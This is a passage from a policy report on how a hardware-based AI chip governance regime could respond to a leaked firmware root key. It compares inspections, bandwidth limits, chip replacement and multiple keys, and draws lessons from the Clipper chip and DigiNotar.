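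Re-running exposes the owner's code, data and model, so it would have to happen in a data centre that both sides trusted. Because results can differ slightly between chip models, the verifier might need some chips from the affected generation. Using them would be safe only if the verifier had loaded their firmware itself and controlled who could touch them.

Network taps could provide separate evidence by copying a random sample of the data that passes between racks, servers or chips. A tap between racks is easier to install but misses traffic between chips in the same server. Tapping every link would require manufacturers to redesign proprietary hardware, some of which shares a package with the AI chip. The owner would also have to leave the data unencrypted or share the encryption key. Researchers are still working out how to check a declared job against its traffic.

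Scher and Thiergart see more promise in limiting how fast data can move. During training, thousands of chips must keep exchanging gradients, the adjustments each group of chips calculates for the model, while a finished model answering questions mostly sends and receives text. Inspectors could therefore have the owner arrange the chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. They could check the cables by eye and watch them with cameras, without seeing any code.

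Training requires far more traffic than running a model. In the earlier example, an H100 running a model with 100 billion parameters produced about 500 tokens a second. A group of 128 would produce 64,000, or roughly 256 kilobytes of text a second. One full set of gradients for that model, at two bytes per parameter, is 200 gigabytes. Even if the limit allowed ten times the normal text traffic, sending one set would take about 22 hours, and ordinary training requires many thousands of exchanges.

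This limit would work whatever firmware the chips ran. However, it might prevent legitimate work with images and video, and it could fail if researchers found ways to train models with far less communication. It would not stop anyone from running a dangerous model that already existed.

A sealed external device could restore more control. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, described earlier, would place a new processor with its own keys beside each old chip. Scher and Thiergart think developers could design one version in one to two years, then mass-produce and install it in about another year. If the device controlled the chip's network connection, it could cut off an unlicensed chip even if that chip was running the thief's firmware. The chip could still work alone but could not join a large training run. But installers would have to reach every chip or server, and the regime would have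 a new set of keys to protect.

### Asking the people who work there

Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology, and large AI projects employ many potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out many of the people who build and maintain the data centres, who would be most likely to notice a technician installing strange firmware.

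An employer might watch its staff for signs that someone was talking to inspectors. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies should regularly send many employees to an office that the inspectors control, so that a visit would not draw suspicion. There, employees could review their employer's declarations and say whether these matched what they had seen. Even someone who knew nothing of a violation could help by pointing out that a hall declared empty was full of servers. In ordinary interviews, inspectors could ask several people the same questions and compare their answers.

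Whistleblowing depends heavily on how many people know about a violation. Suppose each person who knows has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. With 50 people, the chance of at least one report is 64%, but with ten it is only 18%. A state that ran smuggled chips with a small, loyal and closely watched team might keep the secret for years. If AI systems did more of the engineering, fewer people would have to know.

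### What would not return

With these methods, the regime could again count and locate the chips at an open site. It could also roughly estimate their use, though with a margin of error that the chip's own meter was meant to remove. These methods would not restore the automatic shut-off.

Under Petrie's week-long licences, a smuggled chip would have stopped working by itself, wherever it was. With inspections, someone has to find the chip, prove the violation, and persuade a government to act. A government could order an owner to unplug a data centre, and inspectors could easily confirm that it was drawing no power, but if the owner refused, the government would have to send someone to disconnect it.

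### Who could be inspected first

Inspectors could start with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI found that these five companies own 71% of the world's AI computing power, up from 63% in early 2024, though its data does not capture every owner. If each company's affected chips were treated as one fleet, 299 checks per company would total 1,495, but inspectors would have to travel to many sites.

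The remaining 29% is roughly 5.8 million H100-equivalents, and small owners are much harder to sample. At a company with 100,000 chips, 299 checks give a 95% chance of finding a problem that affects 1% of them. At a company with 100 chips, 1% is a single chip, so inspectors would have to check 95 for the same confidence. Covering 1,000 such companies, which together also have 100,000 chips, would take 95,000 checks.

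Inspectors could instead treat the small companies as one group and draw a total of 299 chips from it. They would then visit about 260 companies and check only one chip at most of them. This would show whether there was a widespread problem, but inspectors would learn very little about any one company from a clean result.

Inspectors can't include hidden owners in a sample, because those owners aren't on any list. The Korea Times reports that in 2025 US investigators broke up a suspected smuggling ring that had allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels on shipments with the name of a fake company. Once chips have disappeared that way, the regime has to rely on intelligence agencies, tip-offs and satellite pictures. Scher and Thiergart think agencies might detect a secret site with more than 50,000 AI chips, but satellites are unlikely to distinguish an AI data centre from an ordinary one. A careful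 state could spread its chips over several smaller buildings.

### Who would do the inspecting?

In the United States, the job would fall mainly to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. Avellar, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, says that as of July 2026 BIS was struggling to carry out even its existing checks because of its relatively small budget and outdated technology. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the bureau for fiscal year 2027. Nvidia's sales in its latest quarter averaged more than that every nine hours. BIS also has to police many products besides AI chips, and Avellar expects the money would not fully close the gap.

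Independent auditors could carry out some of the inspections if BIS accredited them, but no accreditation system exists yet. They would also need training and equipment to recognise altered firmware, which an ordinary stock check does not require.

Nvidia has the technical knowledge and, CBS News reports, already plans to check customers' sites after delivery. Its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, could not replace those visits because it cannot identify smuggled chips on its own, according to a TechCrunch report cited by Korea JoongAng Daily.

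Nvidia also has a conflict of interest, since it could lose a customer with every violation it finds. The conflict would be worse after a key theft, because bad results might increase its bill for replacements. Its inspectors could still help by showing others how to read the firmware, while someone else chose the sample and reported the results.

### Objections from owners

Owners have good reasons to dislike inspections, since a visitor might learn who their customers are, how they arrange their machines, or how to break in. Baker and colleagues point out that nuclear inspectors have worked for decades with escorts from the inspected country, and the same could apply in a data centre. Counting chips also reveals much less than checking what they compute. Inspectors could begin with counts and go further only if the counts raised suspicion, or if a treaty depended on limits to training.

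Trade secrets are a harder problem. A stolen AI model could be worth far more than the chips that trained it, and some governments may come to guard their models as closely as military secrets. In the trusted data centre that Baker and colleagues describe, the verifier would supply and protect the computers while the owner controlled the room around them. The owner would search everyone who left, block radio signals, and let out only a small amount of information, such as "pass" or "fail". Nobody has shown that two rival states would trust such a building. Until someone does, network speed limits may be more acceptable because they require no access to code.

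Owners might also fear that sensors and taps could spy on them or sabotage their machines. Both sides could agree on a simple, public design with no internet connection, and the owner could take apart a random sample of the devices before installation. Inspectors would use the same sampling method on the owner's chips.

Cost is less of an obstacle to counting chips than to monitoring them continuously. If inspectors checked 299 chips at each of 500 sites, and each check took half an hour, the work would take about 37 people a year, not including travel and preparation. Installing detailed sensors would be a much larger project. Baker and colleagues say that precise measurement might require a sensor for every chip, which means making and installing millions of them. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but would make cheating easier.

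The owners with the most to hide could refuse to let inspectors in. In nuclear non-proliferation, inspectors can treat a refusal as a sign of a violation, and Baker and colleagues suggest the same for AI. The regime could first ask for an explanation, then demand a focused investigation or a temporary pause in the site's work, and finally impose penalties. None of this would affect a government willing to accept the penalties, but other countries would at least know from the refusal where to direct their intelligence agencies.

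### Why owners must agree to access before a leak

A refusal to admit inspectors is informative only if the owner has already promised them access. Without that promise, an honest cloud company might turn them away on its lawyers' advice or to protect its customers. If the contract of sale or the treaty required access within, say, 48 hours, an owner who refused would be breaking an agreement, and the regulator would not have to guess the owner's reasons.

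The regulator also has the most leverage before the sale. A buyer who wants 50,000 chips will probably accept inspections as a condition of getting them. Once the chips have been delivered and the key has leaked, the vendor can threaten to withhold future chips or support, but it cannot switch off the ones it has sold.

Some of the evidence must also predate the theft. Inspectors need copies of the approved firmware and sales records that the thief has not altered. Scher and Thiergart propose recording a site's normal pattern of power use while an inspector checks the code to confirm that the work is permitted. Later, the inspector could monitor only the power use and ask to see the code again only if the pattern changed. If inspectors first recorded the pattern after the theft, they might take it from chips already running the thief's firmware.

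Delay would also help an owner who was cheating. The owner could spend three months negotiating over escorts and confidentiality, finish a 90-day training run before the first inspector arrived, and then put the approved firmware back on every chip.

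## How should a regime choose between living with the loss, replacing chips and inspecting them?

The right response depends mostly on who holds the chips. Large cloud companies are unlikely to misuse theirs, so inspections are usually enough. Replacement makes most sense for owners the regime distrusts but can still reach. The regime has to accept losing control of chips it cannot reach, and make up for that elsewhere if it can.

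### Accepting the loss

Living with the loss means that the regime stops trying to control what the affected chips do and applies its rules only to newer ones. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), who design on-chip controls, write in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that motivated groups will always have access to some chips outside the system, such as stockpiled older chips and gaming hardware. A leaked root key could add a whole generation of chips to these at once.

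If export controls aim to keep a rival behind, living with the loss can do fairly little harm, because the old chips' share of world capacity shrinks as the industry grows. The regulator can also offset the old chips by letting the rival buy fewer new ones. The United States could do this by lowering an existing cap. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), a January 2026 rule limits shipments of certain chips to China and Macau to 50% of the number shipped to American customers. If American customers bought 1 million of these chips, China could buy 500,000. If China already had 100,000 ungoverned chips of the same kind, lowering the cap to 40% would offset them.

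Offsetting works only while the rival is buying chips. Nvidia said in November 2026 that it had stopped shipping its licensed Hopper chips to China, which leaves a regulator no sales of those chips to cut. Offsetting also limits only the rival's total computing power. It does not prevent a dangerous training run, because 100,000 ungoverned H100s are enough for three of the 32,000-chip runs described earlier, however few new chips the rival can buy.

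A treaty between rivals has a further problem, because the two sides will rarely hold equal numbers of affected chips. Suppose the key is public, country A has 800,000 of the chips and country B has 200,000. Both could ignore the treaty's limits, but A could do so on four times the scale. A could restore the balance by switching off 600,000 chips and letting B's inspectors watch them. If the treaty instead let B buy 600,000 governed chips, the totals would match, but A would still have four times as many ungoverned ones. B might accept this if it was worried about economic competition, but probably not if it feared a secret training run.

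Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that a treaty could deal with chips that never had on-chip controls through a census based on chip makers' records, a register, random inspections, and a recall of some chips to add the controls. If this oversight worked badly, or the chips proved capable of more dangerous work than expected, the parties could reduce the number allowed in one cluster. A treaty could treat chips with a leaked key the same way.

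The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would set a very low limit from the start, requiring any set of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s to be in a declared, monitored facility. Countries would have 120 days to move these chips there and would have to give 14 days' notice before transferring AI chips. A leaked key would do less damage under such a treaty because inspectors would already know where most of the chips were.

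### Would a treaty partner withdraw?

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model of two rivals that have agreed to limit AI development. Either can break the agreement and start a race for dominance. Staying in the agreement is worth 1 to each country, winning the race is worth W, and losing it is worth nothing. The race has a probability c of ending in a catastrophe that is also worth nothing to either side. If there is no catastrophe, the country that broke the agreement first wins with probability p. Staying is the better choice if:

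W × (1 − c) × p < 1

In the paper's example, winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%. Each country does better by staying when p is below 74%.

A leaked key would probably raise p, because a country could free its chips by installing new firmware instead of tampering with them one at a time. If p rose from 60% to 80%, the left side of the formula would rise from 0.81 to 1.08, and breaking the agreement would become worthwhile. Faster detection could bring p back down, since the other country would have more time to respond. It could also offer concessions, which in this example would have to make the agreement about 8% more valuable to the country considering leaving. Aarne and Petrie add that a country caught in a violation could rebuild some trust by temporarily accepting more intrusive inspections.

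Raising the value of winning from 1.5 to 2 lowers the threshold for p from 74% to 56%, so the result is sensitive to that choice. The model also assumes that defeat by a rival is as bad as a catastrophe, which Aarne and Petrie consider unrealistic. A country that minded defeat less would be more tempted to race.

Silent theft of the key endangers a treaty more than a public leak does. Aarne and Petrie warn that a country with a fast, secret way to free its own chips could gain a large advantage while its rivals were still bound by the rules. After a public leak, both sides can free their chips, so each has less to gain from going first. But each may free its chips anyway because it expects the other to do so.

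### Three groups of owners

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) gives a rough idea of how an affected generation might divide by owner, though not of which owners can be trusted with the chips. It uses Epoch AI's data on 20.2 million AI chips, a count that appears to be in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million (78%) to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

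**Cooperative owners** include most large cloud companies. They have valuable businesses to lose if they break the rules, and they want to keep a thief's firmware off their machines. The regime can leave their chips in place, help them control updates, and inspect a sample.

**Owners who are reachable but distrusted** might install the thief's firmware, but they also need something the regime controls, such as new chips. One example would be a data centre in a third country that will not name its customers. After the United States tightened its rules on overseas data centres in November 2026, the Chinese AI company Moonshot AI cancelled a $150 million contract to lease Nvidia chips, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. A regime with this much influence could deny new chips to owners who refuse to exchange their old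 ones.

**Owners out of reach** include smugglers, secret government projects, and governments that refuse inspections whatever the penalty. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a regime can control any chips it knows about, if necessary by cutting off a building's power, so hidden chips are the harder problem. They say satellites can reliably spot data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, because such large cooling equipment is unusual on a small building. Smaller sites are harder to spot, since 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of coolers as a hospital and 100 fit in a shipping container. Deliberate concealment could hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

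Missing chips would also become a bigger problem. Aarne and Petrie point out that a government could pretend to have lost some of its chips and use them in secret. Under a licensing regime, its rivals could insist that nobody renew the missing chips' licences, but once the root key has leaked, they have to assume that every missing chip still works.

### Chips approved for China

The American approvals of chip exports to China show how quickly chips can become hard to recall. By May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 of the 3.4 million chips that companies had asked to ship, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026) reported that records published by a House committee listed orders for Alibaba, Tencent and others as "not shipped".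 If a root key had leaked then, the vendors could have cancelled those orders or used a new key for chips not yet made.

Financial Express, citing Reuters, reported that by November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter mainland China, and that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with the $2.4 billion of Hopper sales to China that Nvidia reported for the quarter to 25 October, which would amount to fewer than 100,000 chips at $25,000 each.

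A vendor might be able to buy back chips from a Hong Kong warehouse, because their owners cannot use them yet, although the Chinese authorities would have to let them leave. Chips already running in a mainland data centre would be much harder to recover, because the owner would have to agree, and probably the Chinese government too. Threatening to withhold new chips would have little effect, since Eastland reported that Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, and Beijing restricts imports of the H200.

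### When is a chip worth replacing?

A regime should replace a chip if the net cost is lower than the expected harm that inspections would fail to prevent over the rest of the chip's relevant life. That harm is:

harm left by inspection = m × u × D × L

Here m is the yearly chance that the owner misuses the chip, u is the share of misuse that inspections would miss, D is the harm from a year of misuse, and L is the number of years the chip will still matter.

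The harm is the hardest part to estimate, but one approach is to start with a forbidden training run. The 10^26-operation run described earlier would use 32,000 H100s for 90 days, or about 8,000 chip-years. If the regime would pay $1 billion to prevent that run, a year of misuse costs $125,000 per chip. The table uses this figure and assumes that each chip matters for three more years. All of its inputs are illustrative.

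| | Cooperative | Reachable but distrusted | Out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of misuse each year | 0.1% | 20% | 90% |
| Share of misuse that inspections miss | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| Harm left by inspection, per chip | $75 | $37,500 | $337,500 |
| Best response | Inspect | Replace, if the cost is low enough | Accept and compensate |

Replacing an H100 would have a net cost of $14,700 to $45,700 by the earlier estimates, which is far too much to spend on a cooperative owner's chip to prevent $75 of harm. The owner might also want protection from malicious firmware, but that would not justify replacement either. If a thief had a 1% chance each year of destroying a $25,000 chip, the expected loss over three years would be only about $750.

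If the regime distrusts a chip's owner, it should replace the chip at the low price and inspect it at the high price. If such owners held a tenth of the H100s and H200s, replacing only their chips would cost about $5 billion to $23 billion, compared with $53 billion to $233 billion for the whole generation.

Owners of chips the regime cannot reach would refuse replacement even for a higher payment, although the formula makes replacement look most worthwhile for those chips. The regime would do better to spend the money on finding hidden sites and preventing new smuggling.

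For distrusted owners, the choice depends heavily on how much misuse inspections miss. With the other assumptions unchanged, inspection is better if inspections miss less than about 20% of misuse, and replacement is better if they miss more than about 61%. Between those figures, the choice depends on the price of replacement.

The choice also depends on the regime's aim. If the aim is to prevent a particular dangerous model, each chip can do more harm every year as algorithms improve. If that harm tripled each year, the total for a distrusted owner's chip would rise from $37,500 to $162,500, and replacement would be worthwhile even at the high price. If the aim is only to keep a rival behind, each chip matters less as world capacity grows. If capacity grew 2.6-fold a year, the total would fall from $37,500 to about $19,000, and replacement would be worthwhile only if it were cheap.

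Replacing cooperative owners' chips would be justified only if preventing a forbidden run were worth about $200 billion, even at the low replacement price. That value could be reasonable under a treaty meant to prevent a catastrophe, since a 1% chance of a $20 trillion disaster has an expected cost of $200 billion.

The formula also spreads the harm evenly over all chips, but an owner with 50 H100s could not carry out a large training run. A regime should therefore begin with distrusted owners who have large fleets. It should also make replacement a condition of buying new chips, because a voluntary offer would mostly attract owners who never planned to misuse theirs.

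### What to do first

| | Suspected theft | Confirmed leak |
|---|---|---|
| First days | Check signing records, save evidence, and tell only those who need to know | Stop putting the old key in new chips, hold deliveries, restrict resales, and warn owners and treaty partners |
| First months | Inspect suspicious sites and delay large export approvals | Count and inspect chips, begin replacing those of distrusted owners, and tighten limits on new chips |
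| Next generation | Use a new key as a precaution | Require distrusted owners to return old chips before they can buy new ones |

In the first days after a confirmed leak, the regime should take the steps that become harder with time. Chips could be moved to another country within days, so restricting resales is more urgent than deciding who will pay for replacements. Every owner should also declare how many affected chips it has and where they are. Even an inaccurate declaration would be useful, because inspectors could later compare it with sales records.

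If a theft is only suspected, the regime can multiply the harm in the formula by the probability that the theft is real. In the earlier example, one anomaly gave a probability of about 20%, which would reduce the expected harm from a distrusted owner's chip from $37,500 to $7,500, less than the cheapest replacement costs. Replacement would become worthwhile at a probability of about 39%, and a second independent anomaly would raise the probability to about 86%.

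Even then, the regime should usually finish inspecting the suspicious sites before it buys replacements. At these figures, waiting a month would cost about $1,000 per chip if the theft was real, while replacing a chip unnecessarily would waste at least $14,700. The regime should buy replacements sooner only if it has strong evidence that someone is about to use the key, for example to shut down a rival's data centres.

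Over the next few months, most of the work would be counting and inspecting chips. If the final Chip Security Act still accepts on-site audits, the Commerce Department could use them in place of timed signals without going back to Congress. However, earlier drafts call only for "periodic" audits, which need not be unannounced. Rehman (2026), a writer with no legal background, points out in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that an owner could therefore move the evidence before auditors arrived. The department would need to require unannounced audits in its own rules.

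Inspectors should start with the distrusted owners, even though cooperative companies have most of the chips. Under a treaty, inspectors should visit both sides at the same time so that neither has to open its data centres first.

The next generation of chips gives the regime its best chance to recover the old ones, because owners will want the new model. It also lets designers rely less on the AI chip's own security. Baker and colleagues note that improving security features inside an AI chip may mean delaying or replacing the whole chip. By contrast, the makers of a separate verification device could improve it without waiting for a new AI chip.

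### What several root keys would achieve

A vendor can limit the damage in advance by using more than one root key. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends different authorisation keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft affects only one batch. Root keys could work the same way if each chip trusted only the key for its own batch.

Suppose a vendor divides its chips equally among ten root keys, and each key has an independent 1% chance of leaking in a year. The chance that at least one leaks is:

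1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 9.6%

If ten keys each cover a tenth of the chips and each has a 1% chance of leaking a year, a leak is almost ten times as likely as with one key, but it exposes only that key's tenth of the chips. The expected loss is still 1% of the fleet a year (10 × 1% × 10%). The chance of losing more than one key in the same year is only about 0.4%, and the chance of losing all ten is negligible.

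| | One key | Ten independent keys | Ten keys with half the risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of any leak in a year | 1% | 9.6% | 5.4% |
| Chance of losing the whole fleet in a year | 1% | 1 in 10^20 | 0.5% |
| Expected share of the fleet lost in a year | 1% | 1% | About 1% |

Smaller losses are easier to pay for. At the low price, the 3% levy described earlier would raise enough in about five months to replace a tenth of the H100s and H200s.

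For a treaty that limits training runs, however, a tenth of the fleet may still be too much. A tenth of 4.3 million chips is 430,000, enough for 13 of the 32,000-chip runs at once. The vendor would need 135 keys to keep every batch below 32,000 chips. If each key had a 1% chance of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 74%.

Changing how the vendor distributes the batches could help more than adding keys. Aarne and Petrie suggest giving each customer a random mix of devices, so that nobody can deliberately buy a whole compromised batch. If the vendor mixed ten keys this way, an owner of 100,000 chips would have only about 10,000 with any one key. After a leak, that owner would need more than nine months to complete the forbidden run on those chips alone. But every leak would affect every large customer, so inspectors would have more sites to visit. The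 regime would also have to watch for owners who traded chips to collect those with the leaked key.

All of this depends on the keys being independent. Ten keys in one vault are not independent, because one break-in or one dishonest administrator could expose them all. Keys in separate vaults could still share a weakness if the vendor used the same faulty signing software or the same signature scheme for all of them. A government might also order the vendor to hand over every key. An intruder who altered the firmware while it was being prepared might not need to steal any keys, if the vendor then signed it with all ten.

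If half of each key's risk comes from shared causes like these, the chance of losing the whole fleet falls only from 1% to 0.5% (last column of the table). To do better, the vendor would need separate sites, staff and equipment for each key, and preferably more than one signature scheme. Ten vaults are also harder to run well than one. If the extra work doubled each key's risk to 2%, the expected loss would double too.

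## Would one leak discredit hardware-based governance as a whole?

A leaked root key would probably end licensing on the affected chips, and it could make legislators unwilling to try licensing again. Location checks and treaty verification are more likely to survive, because regulators can do part of both without relying on the chip. In the closest historical cases, a system's survival depended less on how serious the technical failure was than on whether powerful users still needed the system and had no replacement.

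### The warnings already on record

Opponents of on-chip controls have predicted for two years that the controls would fail, so a leak would seem to prove them right. In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), John Neuffer, president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, said that American chipmakers could not support mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". He also warned that rushing unproven security features into law could undermine global trust in American chips.

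In August 2025, Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argued more broadly against kill switches, calling them "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and comparing them to a car dealer keeping a remote control for a customer's parking brake. Its main technical objection was that a hardwired control creates a single point of failure that the user cannot remove, a description that fits a fused root key well.

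The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, which has long opposed encryption backdoors, warned that an attacker who found a flaw in the tracking mechanism might be able to locate chips in American military systems, because vendors sell the same chips at home and abroad. It said that if the government later required a shut-off mechanism, an attacker might use it to disable chips that hospitals depend on. The Center also warned that older chips could still have a flaw after the rules changed.

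These critics would have the means to promote their view. Eastland reported that at a Senate hearing in December 2026, Senator Jim Banks told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight one of Banks's earlier chip bills. Huang said he did not know the details of that bill.

China's government has already shown how it might respond. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor" risks in the H20, Nvidia's chip for the Chinese market. According to TRT World (2025), the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking and said US experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shut-down technologies were mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or gave anyone remote access or control. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) notes that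 a summons is not usually a penalty under Chinese law.

BusinessLIVE's *Nvidia urges US against location verification, reiterates its chips have no backdoors* (2025) pointed out that the American proposals had not yet become a formal rule and that no technical requirements existed, so a bill was enough to raise the suspicion. A published root key would give Chinese officials something real to cite, which they could use to discourage other countries from buying American chips. Chinese commentators in CTILS's *Experts* (2025) said that a confirmed backdoor would be a huge blow to Nvidia's global business.

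### Would foreign buyers leave?

Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* argues that the Act would raise doubts about the reliability of American AI technology among countries the United States wants as customers. The article favours Congress giving the Bureau of Industry and Security more money and staff instead. Transformer describes a similar worry, that mandatory tracking could push foreign governments towards suppliers such as Huawei, although it noted in 2025 that Chinese chips were still far behind in quality and scale.

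Whether a buyer should switch depends heavily on how far rivals lag behind Nvidia. Suppose a rival's chip costs $25,000, the same as Nvidia's, but does half the work. Switching would cost an extra $25,000 for each Nvidia chip replaced, before electricity. That is far more than the $750 expected loss from malicious firmware in the earlier example, which assumed a 1% risk each year. The risk would have to reach about 33% a year before switching paid off.

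The answer changes if a shutdown would cost far more than the chip. If each destroyed chip meant $250,000 of lost business, a 3% annual risk would be enough to justify switching. A government that ran military or emergency systems on the chips might not accept any known risk, and could switch at almost any price. The rival's chips could also catch up in performance. But they would probably check their firmware with a root key too, so the buyer would still have to trust someone to keep that key secure.

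Buyers have had little chance so far to show what they would do after a leak. Nvidia criticised built-in controls in 2025, then imposed location checks on some of its own customers in 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, it first required cloud companies in the region to enrol in Fleet Intelligence if they wanted to become official partners, a status that brings preferred access to its chips. With that much leverage, Nvidia can probably impose tracking without losing many customers. They might still leave after a leak, or if the software could also switch off their chips.

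### What supporters have promised

Supporters of location checks have mostly not claimed that the checks are impossible to defeat. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* (2025) accepts that checks in software or firmware are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware. It defends them as a cheap deterrent, especially against large data centres, whose owners would have to fake the locations of thousands of chips at once.

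If each smuggled chip had a one in a million chance of revealing its true location on any given day, a smuggler with 100 chips would have about a 4% chance of being caught this way within a year. With 10,000 chips, the chance would be about 97%. This assumes that the chips' mistakes are independent. After a leak, smugglers might all use the same well-tested firmware, which would either work for all of them or expose them all through a single mistake.

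The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, also rejects the claim that the technology is untested. It points to working prototypes on H100 chips and says Nvidia has called software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop". Trade associations wanted the checks validated at global scale first, which the Fund calls a Catch-22 because that would require deploying them.

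Nvidia may have been less doubtful about location checks in private than its trade association was in public. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), Foster told MIT Technology Review that company representatives had said "yes, of course we can do it" in technical discussions. He said they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. His account is relevant to whether location checks can work, but not to whether Nvidia can keep a key secret for ten years.

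### One design, one custodian, or the whole idea?

A leak would not fully vindicate opponents of hardware-based governance. Nvidia's chips rely on signed firmware with or without a governance law, and a thief who could sign that firmware might be able to disable them today. If the vendor's ordinary signing key leaked, the failure would therefore be partly one of product security. But governance would make that key more attractive to steal, and a licensing regime would add another key that could stop chips.

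The system browsers use to recognise genuine websites survived a comparable failure in 2011. Intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates for that system, and created hundreds of false ones. Someone used a false Google certificate to spy on internet users in Iran. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, which went bankrupt within weeks, but websites kept using certificates from other companies. Engineers later built public logs of certificates to make false ones easier to notice.

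Browser makers could remove DigiNotar from their lists of trusted certificate authorities with an update, and its customers could buy new certificates elsewhere. Owners of chips with a single fused key could not remove that key or switch to another. A regime with several vendors and independent keys would be in a better position, since it could stop trusting one key and keep the rest.

The record of those other keys should also affect how much people conclude from one leak. Suppose a legislator thinks it equally likely that root keys are safe, with a 1% chance of leaking each year, or unsafe, with a 10% chance. One leak then occurs in n key-years, where ten keys in use for five years count as 50. The probability of exactly one leak is:

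P(one leak) = n × r × (1 − r)^(n − 1)

where r is the annual chance of a leak. If a single key leaks within its first five years, the formula gives 4.8% for safe keys and 32.8% for unsafe ones, so the legislator should now be about 87% confident that root keys are unsafe. If one key leaks among ten that have been in use for five years, the figures are 30.6% and 2.9%, and that confidence should fall from 50% to about 9%.

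The same event could therefore discredit a young regime with one key and slightly reassure people about an older one with many. The reassurance assumes that the other nine keys are safe, and their clean record is much weaker evidence of that if nobody has looked for silent thefts.

### The Clipper chip

Nvidia and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law use the Clipper chip as their main historical warning. The Clinton administration introduced the chip, designed by the National Security Agency (NSA), in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls while letting the police listen with legal authority. The government would hold a copy of each chip's secret key, split between two agencies so that neither could use it alone.

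At the start of a call, the chip sent a 128-bit block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field. The block contained the key for that call, encrypted so that only someone with the chip's own secret key could recover it. The receiving chip decrypted the call only if the block passed a 16-bit check.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that this check was too short. One in 65,536 random blocks would pass it, so a user could try random blocks until the chip accepted one. On the equipment he tested, this took about 42 minutes on average. The user could then hold an encrypted call that the police could not decrypt, even if they had both halves of the chip's key.

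Blaze found that a user could keep the chip's encryption while evading the government's access. His method did not let an outsider listen to anyone's calls, which is nearly the opposite of the Center's claim that the flaw "allowed unauthorized access through this very backdoor". Similarly, a smuggler with forged firmware would keep an AI chip's computing power while evading its licence check.

The flaw cannot explain most of the opposition to Clipper, because the opposition came first. In a Time/CNN poll in early 1994, before Blaze's work became public, 80% of the Americans polled opposed the chip after hearing it explained. Critics disliked the government's access to the keys and the secrecy of the encryption method. Foreign customers had an obvious reason to avoid a telephone whose keys the American government held. Anyone who wanted encryption without these conditions could already download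 Pretty Good Privacy, a free program for encrypting email and files.

If anything, Blaze's discovery made Clipper slightly more attractive to people who wanted privacy, but it mainly weakened the government's case for the chip. Officials had been asking honest users to accept government access so that the police could listen to criminals, and criminals could now avoid that access. The NSA replied that anyone who wanted to evade a wiretap would choose simpler methods. This was true, but it did little to help the case for Clipper.

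In July 1994, several weeks after the flaw became news, Vice President Al Gore told a member of Congress that the administration would consider other approaches for computer networks. The timing suggests that the flaw contributed to this retreat, though companies and civil liberties groups were also pressing for it. The government could have fixed the flaw with a longer check, but it would still have struggled to create demand for the product.

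After Clipper failed, the administration continued to promote other ways of storing copies of encryption keys for several years, and largely gave up only when it relaxed its export rules for encryption in 2000. Thirty years later, opponents of a different technology still cite Clipper. People could likewise repeat a simplified story about a leaked root key long after vendors had fixed the cause.

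### Confidential computing after 2025

Cloud companies sell "confidential computing", which protects a customer's data from the people who run the computers. It uses attestation to show the customer that the protection is working. In 2025, academic researchers extracted attestation keys from current Intel and AMD server processors. With those keys, a dishonest operator could present an unprotected machine as a protected one.

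Intel and AMD did not recall the processors or promise a fix. They said the products were not designed to resist attacks by someone with physical control of the machine, and that customers should rely on guarded buildings. For many customers this was good enough. A bank that rents computers from a large cloud company mostly worries about hackers and careless administrators, and the cloud company already guards its data centres.

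Some blockchain networks had a much larger problem, because they let strangers run the machines and relied on attestation instead of trusting the operator. Several companies in that industry responded by supplementing attestation with a shared register that links individual machines to data centres that someone has checked. A chip regulator would probably supplement attestation in much the same way, using inspections and sales records.

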